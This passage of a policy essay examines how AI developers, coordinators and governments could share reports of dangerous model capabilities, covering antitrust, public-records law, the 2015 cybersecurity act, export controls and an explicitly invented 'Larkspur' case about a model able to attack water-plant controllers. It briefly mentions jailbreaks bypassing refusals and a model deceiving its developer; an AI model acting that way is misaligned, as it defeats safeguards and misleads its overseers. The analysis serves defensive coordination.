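Politics may also influence selection. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could be turned against companies that are in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. The concern is reasonable, since the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared. Written criteria and reasons would make such abuse easier to spot:

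> The Coordinator shall publish its entry requirements, answer applications within 30 days and give reasons for any refusal. It shall choose the recipients of a warning only by their ability to reduce the danger and protect the information. A defender that cannot meet the security requirements may name a vendor, sector centre or national response team to receive warnings on its behalf.

### Recipients that compete with the finder

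Google and Microsoft were Glasswing launch partners, and both develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic could not reasonably exclude them, because they maintain browsers and operating systems that billions of people use. Many capability reports will likewise need to go to the finder's rivals or customers, since these are often the companies best able to respond.

A competitor gains something even from a careful report. The result of a test shows that a goal is achievable, and the cost per attempt gives some idea of how efficient the model is. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement handles this by listing permitted uses, but its members can use what they learn for safe development, which is hard to separate from development in general. An agreement can add a separation between people:

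> The Defender shall not use a report to develop or sell a competing product, advertise its early access, or trade securities. Anyone who sees detailed test results from a competitor's model shall not work on training a competing model for 6 months.

The six-month rule will be too hard to follow for a small developer whose safety and training staff are the same people. Such a developer can instead receive a description of the test and run it on its own model. The ban on trading matters because a warning about a serious flaw in a listed company's product could move its share price.

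Competition between defenders is a separate problem. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that advantage in cybersecurity, which for decades came mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, now also depends on access to models. If one bank gets a model three months before another, it can repair its systems first and advertise the difference. If one security company gets Athena's warnings and a rival doesn't, only the first company's customers are protected during the embargo.

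Not every company can get every early warning, because sharing them that widely would destroy the secrecy that makes them useful. The coordinator can limit the unfairness by alerting direct competitors at the same time when they face the same danger. It should make an exception only when one company has to act first, such as the only vendor that can write the patch.

The finder has commercial interests too. Participants in Project Glasswing pay to use Anthropic's model after their credits run out, and OpenAI's partners build products on its models. It is fine for a finder to sell defensive tools, but it should not require defenders to buy one to receive a warning.

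### Governments that also attack

A government agency that learns of a weakness can help fix it or use it against a foreign target. The early-access scheme sharpens this conflict because the NSA, which also collects foreign intelligence, decides which models the scheme covers. The Congressional Research Service expects the review period to give agencies time to examine models for both offensive and defensive uses. In a memorandum signed three days after the order, President Trump also directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

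Outsiders would have trouble noticing if an agency used early access for attacks. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said in The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public would not know if governments were using potentially harmful capabilities that companies were building or testing. There is no public evidence that an agency has misused access this way, but according to Babu, the Pentagon was using Mythos in May to find and patch vulnerabilities across the government.

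#### How the US decides whether to disclose

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software vulnerabilities that its agencies find. The White House published the current charter in 2017. An agency that finds a vulnerability not yet known to the public submits it with a recommendation to tell the vendor or keep it secret. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a board with members from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments decides, by majority vote if necessary.

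The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attack could do and how likely others are to find the same flaw. It weighs these factors against the vulnerability's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and against the effects on US companies and allies. If the board keeps a vulnerability secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. The NSA provides the secretariat.

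This is better than letting each agency decide alone, but it would not protect a finder well. The process deals with flaws in products and systems, so it has no obvious place for a model's ability to attack water plants. Its individual decisions are normally secret. The charter also says that agreements with private or foreign partners may restrict what the government can disclose. A badly written confidentiality clause could therefore give an agency a reason not to tell a vendor about a flaw, so the agreement should always permit that disclosure.

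A related problem in Europe is deciding when a national response team may withhold a vulnerability notification from its foreign counterparts. CERT.at (2025), Austria's team, says that a link to a national security incident can justify a delay but that a vendor's promise to publish soon does not. An AI agreement should be stricter, because "national security" could describe almost any serious capability report.

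#### A clause against offensive use

> A government party shall use a report, and any model access that comes with it, only to check the finding and protect systems. It shall not use them to carry out cyberattacks, collect intelligence or develop weapons, or give them to staff who do that work. It shall not delay a warning or a repair to keep a weakness available for its own use. This clause does not cover information that the party obtained independently, if dated records show this. The party shall ask its inspector general to check compliance every year and tell the Coordinator the number of violations.

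An intelligence agency could never sign without the exception for independent knowledge, because one report might force it to stop using something it already knew. The exception is also the easiest part of the agreement to abuse. Dated records help show what the agency knew before a report, and an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) can read classified records that the coordinator cannot.

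The restriction applies to staff instead of whole agencies because the NSA also has people who defend networks. It also keeps the report from intelligence analysts who could help rank it, but the coordinator can still ask them about the threat without sending Larkspur's results.

Officials may resist any such limit. In May, Government Executive's *White House weighs reining in contractors’ control over how agencies use AI* (2026) reported on a draft policy under which the government could use technology it buys without a vendor's conditions. The policy need not apply to a report that a finder volunteers, because the government isn't buying it. Drafters should still keep the limit out of any contract that sells the agency a model, where it could conflict with the policy.

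Even a signed clause would be hard to enforce against a secret operation. Someone who finds a software vulnerability can get stronger protection by telling the vendor at the same time as the government, but that does not work for a capability that no vendor can patch. Larkspur can withhold its prompts and tool setup, but if it gives the government 30 days with the model, agency staff may be able to work out the attack on their own. Larkspur should therefore insist on this clause before it grants access, while it can still refuse.

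## Legal protections a contract cannot supply

An agency that signs the agreement can promise Larkspur not to misuse its report. The promise does not bind people who never signed, such as a customer who sues over a break-in, a journalist who requests the report under a public-records law, or a prosecutor who thinks the test was a crime. The parties also cannot exempt themselves from a statute by contract. Careful wording reduces most of these risks, but only a legislature or an agency can remove them.

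### Antitrust law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most exchanges of information between competitors by their overall effect on competition, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever their purpose. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so a company's lawyers worry about lawsuits even when regulators are friendly.

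Companies faced the same problem in cybersecurity, where by 2014 lawyers had told some of them that exchanging threat information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) replied in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as Schnabel and Crane recount in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The statement concerned technical material such as attack signatures and defensive measures, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. That material reveals little about a company's prices, output, customers or plans.

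A capability report reveals more. Larkspur's first notice compares its unreleased model with the previous one, gives the computing cost of each attack and discloses that the company has postponed the release. A rival reading the notice learns that it has a few extra weeks to launch its own product. If three rivals read it and all postpone their launches, a plaintiff could call that an agreement to limit output, even if each company decided alone.

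The agreement's own 72-hour pause before release creates a similar problem. If developers all sign one text, competitors have promised the same delay in the same document. A court might well accept such a short delay with an obvious safety purpose, but it would be safer for each developer to make this promise in a separate agreement with the coordinator, which other developers cannot enforce. The main text can then keep competitors away from the subject:

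> The Coordinator shall remove release dates, prices, costs, customers and training methods from a report before any competitor of the Finder receives it. Each party shall decide alone how to respond. Competitors shall not discuss the timing of releases with one another unless a statute or written government clearance allows it.

Antitrust law probably makes sharing slower and narrower without stopping it, though it is hard to tell how much sharing it prevents. Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Schnabel and Crane add that researchers who need a lawyer's approval for each conversation often don't bother to ask. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also discourage companies from cooperating. OpenAI's policy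 chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

#### What the 2026 bill would change

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for a House companion introduced the same day. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the development, testing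 or release of AI to reduce those risks. Before a joint delay, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the proposed restriction.

The bill covers most of the dual-use capabilities that an information-sharing agreement would. Its list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement. It also includes theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security. Model flaws count if they allow unauthorised access that either creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes or benefits one of those countries. The list omits large-scale persuasion, which O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make reportable.

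The conditions are fairly strict. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. Recipients would need internal controls against other uses of the information. The six-month separation between staff who read a competitor's results and staff who train competing models would help show that these controls exist.

The exemption for sharing does not permit exchanges of "price or cost information". Larkspur's figure of $300 per attempt describes what an attacker would pay, but it also suggests what the model costs to run, so a cautious lawyer would replace it with "an ordinary hobbyist's budget". The exemption for delays requires notice of a specific risk, which developers cannot give when they promise in advance to pause after every report. To rely on this exemption, they might have to file a notice in each case,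 within hours of a discovery.

The exemption is also only a defence, so a company would still have to prove its case in court. The Justice Department could seek an injunction if the company failed to do so, or if the collaboration was likely to increase the risks overall.

#### The case for and against an exemption

Schnabel and Crane argue that official guidance would help but would not be enough, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or states. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months. An article in Lawfare argues that competition already rewards companies for cutting corners on safety, so even an unfounded fear of enforcement does damage. Schnabel and Crane are arguing for their own idea, since they helped shape the bill through the Law Reform Institute. But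 they are right that the 2014 statement did not settle the matter for cybersecurity companies, because Congress passed an exemption the following year.

Antitrust enforcers are unconvinced that AI companies need an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one and compared them to digging a moat, since an exemption could protect large AI companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that companies need no exemption for legitimate security work because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any AI company with a concrete concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology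 companies also fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. An article in ProMarket warns that a defensive coalition of AI companies could become a front for a cartel, and recommends that companies ask the Justice Department to review their plans first.

These objections are much stronger against joint delays than against sharing. Both sides think current law already allows a good deal of technical sharing, and an exemption would mostly reduce companies' legal fees and hesitation. A joint delay restricts output, and Schnabel and Crane concede that public safety has not successfully excused such restrictions. That is why they want a statute and why enforcers are wary of one. Congress could exempt sharing without exempting joint delays. Defenders would lose little, because each developer can still individually promise the government a delay.

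#### Where the bill stands

The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee on introduction, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) records no later step. Supporters have also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill. Representative Bob Latta proposed this in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported a similar effort in the Senate in September. Citing one unnamed person, Bloomberg reported that an annual defence bill now includes the legislation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which does not specify the version.

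Latta's June text would require notice to both the FTC and the Justice Department, and either agency could seek an injunction if it decided that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill removes the FTC's role and gives the Justice Department narrower grounds for seeking an injunction. Neither version protects companies today, and any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

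### Public records

The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

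A contract is useful here because it can contain that promise, but it cannot create a new exemption. The standard ISAA lists certain information as automatically exempt, but the list only records the parties' view of the law, and a judge decides whether the information is exempt if a requester sues.

Exemption 4 fits poorly with university researchers' findings and the government's own test results. A university researcher's finding may not be "commercial". In 1974, a federal appeals court ruled that a non-commercial scientist's research designs did not qualify, even though other scientists might have copied them. The exemption also requires the agency to obtain the information from someone outside the federal government. If CAISI tests Larkspur's model and writes up its own results, exemption 4 may protect only the parts that reveal what Larkspur supplied. The government could classify the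 most dangerous results, which would bring them under another exemption, but then most utilities could not read them.

> The Finder shall mark the confidential parts of each report, and every government party promises to keep those parts private. A government party that receives a request for a report shall tell the Finder within 2 working days. It shall give the Finder at least 10 working days to object before releasing anything, unless the law requires a faster answer.

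The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers stronger protection for some reports. It covers information about the security of critical infrastructure that is not normally public and that someone voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security. The sender must include a statement requesting the Act's protection. The department then cannot release the information under the Freedom of Information Act. If the sender submitted it in good faith, neither the government nor anyone else may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the sender's consent. Officials can still use it to investigate crimes, and plaintiffs can obtain the same facts from another source, such as a company's own files.

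Larkspur's finding about water plants fits this Act well. A report that a model can redesign a toxin fits less well, because the danger is to people and not obviously to any particular infrastructure. Another agency can forward a submission to Homeland Security, but the Act does not protect a report that CAISI receives and does not forward. The coordinator should therefore add the required statement to its reporting form and send eligible reports through Homeland Security, even when another agency will lead the response.

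Federal exemptions alone also do not protect copies held outside the federal government. Many water utilities belong to cities, so a local newspaper could request Larkspur's warning under a state records law. Most states exempt some security information, but the wording varies. The 2002 Act overrides state disclosure laws for protected information that the federal government passes on. For other reports, the simplest precaution is to give public utilities a short warning about the controller, without test results.

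### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, distinct from the agency CISA) protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises the main protections. Companies get an antitrust exemption when they share with one another, and federal and state public records laws do not apply to the information they share. They also keep their trade secret rights and legal privilege in that information.

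The Act gives companies protections that no contract could. It shields them from lawsuits over the sharing itself, including lawsuits by people who were not party to any agreement. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), says much of the Act's value comes from overriding conflicting state law and authorising sharing "notwithstanding" any other law. A company's lawyers can therefore approve an exchange without checking every privacy, communications and competition statute that might apply.

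To receive these protections, a company has to remove personal information that is not directly related to a threat. To be protected from lawsuits when it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use the channel that Homeland Security runs, so an urgent email to a contact at the Treasury may not qualify.

#### What its definitions reach

Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computer systems. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that the February renewal left its definitions unchanged. There is little case law on them, so the answers in this table are estimates.

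| Finding | Does the Act cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An unpatched vulnerability in a water controller | Yes | The Act covers any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control |
| Stolen model weights or poisoned training data | Usually | Someone has compromised the confidentiality or integrity of a computer system |
| A jailbreak | Unclear | It defeats a safeguard, but the safeguard may protect the public and not the system; the Act also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service |
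| A model's skill at hacking | Partly | The methods it used may count, but its score on a test may not |
| A model's ability to design a toxin | No | No computer system is under threat |
| A model that deceives its developer | Usually not | Deception alone is not an attack on a system, although a break-in would be |

The Act covers ordinary vulnerabilities that an AI model finds and many attacks on AI systems, but not the biological findings for which there is also no federal clearinghouse. Schnabel and Crane therefore slightly overstate the gap when they write that the Act does not cover the current set of AI risks. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) also slightly overstates it when it says there is no equivalent protection for sharing AI threats.

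Larkspur should therefore report the two controller vulnerabilities separately from what the model did to the simulated plant. The vulnerability report can go through Homeland Security's channel with the Act's full protection. The report on the model's actions should be marked as critical infrastructure information. If Larkspur combines them, its lawyers will have to argue about which sentences the Act covers.

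#### The lapse and the renewals

The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until 3 February, when President Trump signed a retroactive renewal that ran to 30 September. In September, Congress passed another extension in a stopgap funding bill, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported. The Act now expires on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

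The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders in November to support it. The Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill by then, because a July vote to start had failed 50–46. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has also held up a long renewal over free speech concerns. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and in early December lawmakers had not agreed on overall spending, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The White House has already sent Congress its requests for the next stopgap. Another short extension by that date therefore looks more likely than a ten-year renewal.

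Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the 2025 lapse appeared to have a limited effect on real-world sharing. Industry groups, however, told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. They want a long renewal and have reason to exaggerate, but the lapse lasted only six weeks, which is too short to test their claim. Companies could expect Congress to restore the protections, and many had sharing contracts that still applied. They might behave differently if Congress let the Act expire permanently.

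If the Act expires, it continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force. A finder with a vulnerability ready to report on 10 December should not wait until the following week. For later reports, the agreement can keep the parties' own duties in place:

> If the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expires, the parties shall continue to handle information as the Act required on its last day in force. The Coordinator shall remind every party of an expiry date 10 working days in advance. While the Act is not in force, a Finder may ask the Coordinator to withhold a report from the Finder's competitors, but shall still send the report to the Coordinator.

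This clause only prevents the parties from abandoning their own rules amid confusion. It does not stop an outside plaintiff from suing or a judge from ordering an agency to release a record.

#### Regulators and lawsuits

Companies also worry that a regulator will use a voluntary report against them. Under the 2015 Act, federal and state authorities may not use shared threat information to regulate a company's lawful activities or bring an enforcement action over them. Wiley Rein's September alert on Gold Eagle lists this among the Act's protections. Regulators may still use the information to help write cybersecurity rules. The government may also use it to respond to a specific threat of death or serious harm, and to prosecute some crimes, including espionage and identity fraud.

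No comparable rule exists for biological capabilities. An agency that signs the agreement can accept its limits on how reports are used only as far as the law allows, and a regulator in another state has not agreed to them. The practical solution is to send such reports to a coordinator with no enforcement powers and give regulators only what the law requires. Congress could provide a better solution by extending the 2015 Act's rule on regulatory use to capability reports. Regulators would lose little, since most of these reports would not exist without a voluntary scheme.

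Lawsuits over the danger itself are harder to limit. The 2015 Act protects only the sharing of information, so a hospital that suffers an attack could still sue Larkspur for releasing an unsafe model. The hospital's patients could sue the hospital if it ignored a warning. Nothing in the Act creates a duty to respond to shared information, but the agreement does, and a plaintiff might try to rely on that duty.

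> Only the parties, and people whom a clause expressly allows to enforce it, have rights under this agreement. Receiving a warning is not an admission that the Defender was at fault or could have prevented the harm.

This prevents most outsiders from suing for breach of the agreement, but it doesn't stop them from using the warning as evidence that the hospital knew about the danger. A legislature could forbid that, but it should not give defenders complete immunity, because a hospital that could ignore warnings without liability would have less reason to act on them. The 2002 Act takes a better approach by keeping the submitted document out of civil cases while letting plaintiffs prove the same facts in other ways.

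### Tests that may be crimes

No private agreement can authorise a crime, and testing AI models for the most dangerous capabilities can come close to one. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about their design is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. This holds even if the author doesn't work for the government and has never seen a classified document. If a model under test combines public physics papers into a workable design, its output could in principle be Restricted Data.

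The closest court case did not settle whether the government can keep privately developed ideas secret. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article relied on interviews and unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the question.

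A tester who reports such an output to the government is unlikely to go to prison. The Act's main offences require an intention to harm the United States or help another country, or at least a reason to believe that this will happen. The risk increases if the tester emails the text to colleagues, stores it on an ordinary server or sends it to a foreign evaluator. An agreement can reduce that risk:

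> If a model's output appears to contain nuclear weapons information, the tester shall stop the test and shall not copy, forward or summarise the output. The tester shall disconnect the system holding the output and telephone the Coordinator, giving only the model's name, the time and the general subject. The Coordinator shall arrange for cleared staff to collect or examine the output.

The tester should not delete the output without instructions, since the government may need it to judge how serious the finding is. It would be better still to leave the detailed nuclear questions to Department of Energy laboratories, whose staff have clearances and secure computers. The department could also publish a procedure for private testers. This would not change the Atomic Energy Act, but a tester who followed the procedure would have good evidence of acting properly.

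For biology and chemistry, legality usually depends more on what the tester does after seeing the model's output than on the output itself. US law prohibits developing biological weapons but allows work with dangerous agents for protective or other peaceful purposes. Possessing some of these agents requires government registration, and making a controlled drug requires a licence. A model developer rarely has either, so it should report the result as unconfirmed and let the coordinator find a laboratory that can check it legally.

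Sexual images of children are illegal in themselves, and US law has no general exception for safety testing, so a developer cannot test its model by asking it to make such images and counting how often it succeeds. In November 2025, the British government proposed a law to let authorised testers do this without committing an offence. Only a legislature can grant such permission. Limiting it to particular testers seems sensible, because offenders could easily abuse a general exception.

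Prosecutors can also announce that they will not bring certain cases. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the federal computer crime law. This policy helps someone who breaks into a system to find a vulnerability, but it less clearly covers someone who gets a chatbot to explain nerve agents. The department could extend it to testing for dangerous capabilities. State prosecutors could still bring charges and private companies could still sue, so researchers would still need the contractual safe harbour.

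### Reports that cross borders

A capability found in California may threaten a water plant in Poland, and the evaluator who confirms it may work in London. None of the US protections applies fully in that situation, and several other laws may hinder information-sharing.

The 2015 Act authorises sharing with private companies, including foreign ones, but its definition of a "non-Federal entity" excludes foreign governments and some organisations they control. The 2026 antitrust bill uses the same definition. The Act therefore does not protect a US company from lawsuits if it reports a vulnerability directly to Poland's national response team. The company could ask CISA to pass on the warning, but that adds a step during an emergency. US antitrust exemptions also do not bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking EU competition law.

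#### Export controls

US export rules restrict the transfer of certain technology to other countries. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so even a report that stays in Larkspur's office might need a licence if some engineers there are on temporary visas.

Published information is generally free of these controls, which creates an odd incentive to publish. A researcher may need a licence to send a finding privately to a foreign defender but not to post it online. The government has largely solved this problem for software vulnerabilities, because its controls on hacking technology do not apply to information that people exchange to report or fix them. A report that a model can attack water plants does not clearly qualify for this exception, because there may be no vulnerability to fix, and a report about making a toxin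 certainly does not.

Larkspur's first notice is probably safe to send abroad because it leaves out the method. The prompts and tool setup are more likely to need a licence, which is another reason to leave them with the finder. Access to the model itself is the least certain, because the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models for 18 days in June and could do the same to another developer's.

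> The Finder shall state in each report whether any part of it is subject to export controls. The Coordinator shall prepare a version without those parts within 24 hours, so that foreign defenders do not have to wait for a licence.

The Commerce Department could do more by creating an exception for capability warnings, limited to named recipients in allied countries. The exception would do little harm to security, because the warnings would go to people whose systems are already at risk.

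#### Data protection and government secrecy

Most capability reports contain little personal data beyond the names of contacts. But a report about attackers may list the accounts and internet addresses they used, which EU law can treat as personal data. Cybersecurity is a recognised reason for handling such data, but sending it outside the EU requires a further legal basis.

A contract can supply the missing protection for data sent abroad. The European Commission publishes standard clauses for these transfers, and companies that adopt them unchanged can usually rely on them. The clauses suit private defenders better than a US agency, which cannot promise to resist its own government's demands. If the agency does not need to know who owns the attackers' accounts, the sender should remove those details.

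Secrecy laws can also prevent a government from sending a warning back to whoever reported the result. A British government tester may use classified information to confirm Larkspur's result but be unable to explain to Larkspur why it is confident. Governments that share intelligence normally require the recipient to get permission before passing it on, whatever a private agreement provides. The tester can still give an unclassified answer, such as "the result is genuine; treat it as urgent", and that should count as a complete response under the agreement.

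Some countries require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. China's 2021 rules give makers of network products two days to report a vulnerability in their products. The rules also restrict sharing unpublished vulnerabilities with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the water controller's maker also sells it in China, Larkspur's private warning could reach a Chinese ministry long before any utility installs a patch.

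> Before it receives any report, each party shall tell the Coordinator about any law that could force it to give the report to a foreign government. The Coordinator may send that party a shorter warning, or withhold technical details until a fix is nearly ready.

A company cannot agree to break the law of a country where it operates, so the clause requires only that the company be honest in advance about its legal obligations there. The clause will sometimes delay a repair, because the controller's maker needs the technical details to write a patch. The coordinator then has to decide whether a fast repair is worth the risk of another government learning those details.

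### Risks, clauses and laws

| Risk | What a contract clause can do | Law or official action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust claim over shared findings | Remove costs, prices and release dates; have each company decide alone | Federal guidance for a start; a statute to stop private and state claims |
| Antitrust claim over a delayed release | Have each developer promise the delay separately to the coordinator | A statutory exemption, if Congress wants competitors to agree on delays |
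| Release under a public-records law | Promise confidentiality, mark sensitive parts and give the finder time to object | An exemption for capability reports that also covers researchers' findings, government test results and state copies |
| Lawsuit over the sharing itself | Stop the parties from suing one another | Long-term renewal of the 2015 Act, with definitions that include capabilities and model flaws |
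| Lawsuit over the underlying danger | Limit who can enforce the agreement and state that a warning is not an admission | A rule that keeps the report itself out of civil cases |
| Use by a regulator | Limit use by the agencies that sign; send reports to a coordinator with no enforcement powers | The 2015 Act's limit on regulatory use, extended to capability reports |
| Prosecution for a test | Stop the test, isolate the output and call cleared staff | Permission in law for particular testers; published policies from prosecutors and the Department of Energy |
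| Export controls | Send foreign defenders a version without controlled details | A Commerce Department exception for warnings to named recipients |
| Transfer of personal data | Remove it or use the EU's standard clauses | An agreement between governments, where an agency needs the data |
| Foreign laws that require disclosure | Have parties declare them before receiving reports | An agreement between governments |

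## A worked case from discovery to release, with a leak

The Larkspur example, which is invented along with all its figures, can show how the clauses work together. In it, an unreleased model can attack the software that controls water treatment plants. About 2,000 plants use the affected controller.

The table shows the plan if nobody leaks. Day 0 is the day of the first notice, and the clause numbers refer to the one-page skeleton.

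| Date | Step | Clause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March, 16:00 | Testers see the result | 3, reporting | Does it meet a trigger? |
| 10 March, 18:00 (day 0) | Larkspur notifies the coordinator and reports two vulnerabilities to the controller's manufacturer | 3, reporting | Report now or test further? |
| 11 March (day 1) | The coordinator checks the test records and ranks the report | 5, routing | Warn defenders now or wait for someone to repeat the result? |
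| 12 March (day 2) | The first 10 recipients hear | 4, labels; 8, onward sharing | How many to tell, and how much? |
| 12 March to 9 April | The manufacturer writes a patch in private | 6, use; 7, security; 9, embargo; 11, response | Which precautions can wait for the patch? |
| 9 April (day 30) | The patch is ready, and 30 large utilities hear | 8, onward sharing | Ship the patch or test it for longer? |
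| 17 April (day 38) | 110 smaller utilities hear | 8, onward sharing | Are the first two groups coping? |
| 24 April (day 45) | Public notice; anyone can get the patch | 9, embargo | Publish or extend by 14 days? |
| 8 June (day 90) | The embargo on the capability ends, and Larkspur releases LK-7 | 9, embargo | Release or renew? |

### The early choices

Larkspur has 72 hours to report but does so after 26. It could use the other 46 hours to run 20 more attempts. If LK-7 kept succeeding at the same rate, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would narrow from 6–44% to about 9–36%, but utilities would still need to do the same things.

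The coordinator has a similar choice on 11 March. Government testers could repeat the result, but they would need a week, about a sixth of the embargo, so the coordinator sends the first warning marked "unverified" and confirms the finding later. In the cyber scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, CISA verifies the result before it alerts the National Security Council, which makes sense for a decision at that level.

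The release date is mostly up to Larkspur. The agreement would let it release LK-7 at 18:00 on 13 March, when the 72-hour pause ends and no plant has a patch yet. Larkspur decides on its own to wait until June. Many real developers would resist losing three months of sales, and might release a version that refuses to attack control systems. That is defensible if the safeguards are good, but one jailbreak would bypass the refusals. While it waits, Larkspur can use LK-7 to look for weaknesses in other controllers, as the developer and federal agencies do in the 2024 scenario.

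### How many defenders to tell

Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking during the 45-day embargo. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for 10 recipients, 33% for 40 and 78% for 150.

More recipients can also protect more plants. The first 10 recipients are the manufacturer, eight maintenance companies and CISA, which already coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities in industrial control systems. Together they can protect 1,000 of the 2,000 plants. The 30 large utilities add 500 plants and the 110 smaller ones add 300. The last 200 belong to operators that the coordinator cannot reach before the public notice.

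The last column multiplies the chance of no leak by the share of plants that the recipients can protect.

| Who hears in private | Chance of a leak | Plants they can protect | Expected share protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the start | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| 40 from the start | 33% | 75% | 50% |
| 150 from the start | 78% | 90% | 20% |
| 10 from the start, 30 more on day 30, 110 more on day 38 | 31% | 90% | 62% |

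The calculation for notice in waves assumes that the risk builds up evenly over time. A utility that knows for 15 of the 45 days has a third of the full risk, so 30 of them add as much risk as 10 recipients who know for all 45. The 110 smaller utilities know for 7 days and add as much as 17 such recipients. All recipients together carry the same risk as 37 who know for the full period, so the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99³⁷, or about 31%.

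Notifying people in waves works better here because utilities can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet. If they were told in March, they would have to keep the vulnerability secret for a month and could do little about it. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* recommends much the same order, in which those who write the patch are told early and those who install it can be told later, unless the installers can take useful precautions in the meantime.

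Notifying recipients in waves loses its advantage if the later groups are slow. If the smaller utilities also need 15 days, the chance of a leak rises to 43% and the expected share protected falls to 51%, about the same as telling 40 recipients from the start. The coordinator can save the utilities some time by asking them in March for a routine inventory of all their controllers, without mentioning the vulnerable one. Waves are also the wrong choice if attackers are already using the vulnerability.

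The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products, in waves. Members get the details five days, 24 hours or six hours before the monthly updates, depending on their tier, and a small invited group helps test the guidance. Companies with a record of sharing threat data and protecting customers get five days. Companies that must by law pass vulnerabilities on get six hours and no working attack code. These periods can be so short because the patch is about to come out. A water utility that has to schedule a shutdown would need longer notice.

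#### Changing the assumptions

The true chance of a leak is unknown and hard to measure. CERT/CC's illustration uses 0.1% for each party, which gives a 1% chance of a leak with 10 parties, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. CERT/CC notified even more vendors, 1,643, about the Log4j vulnerability and thinks it missed some. At 0.1%, telling all 150 recipients at the start would protect an expected 77% of plants, telling 40 would protect 72%, and telling them in waves would protect 87%. Waves protect the most plants at both leak rates, but the choice between telling 40 and telling 150 depends on the rate.

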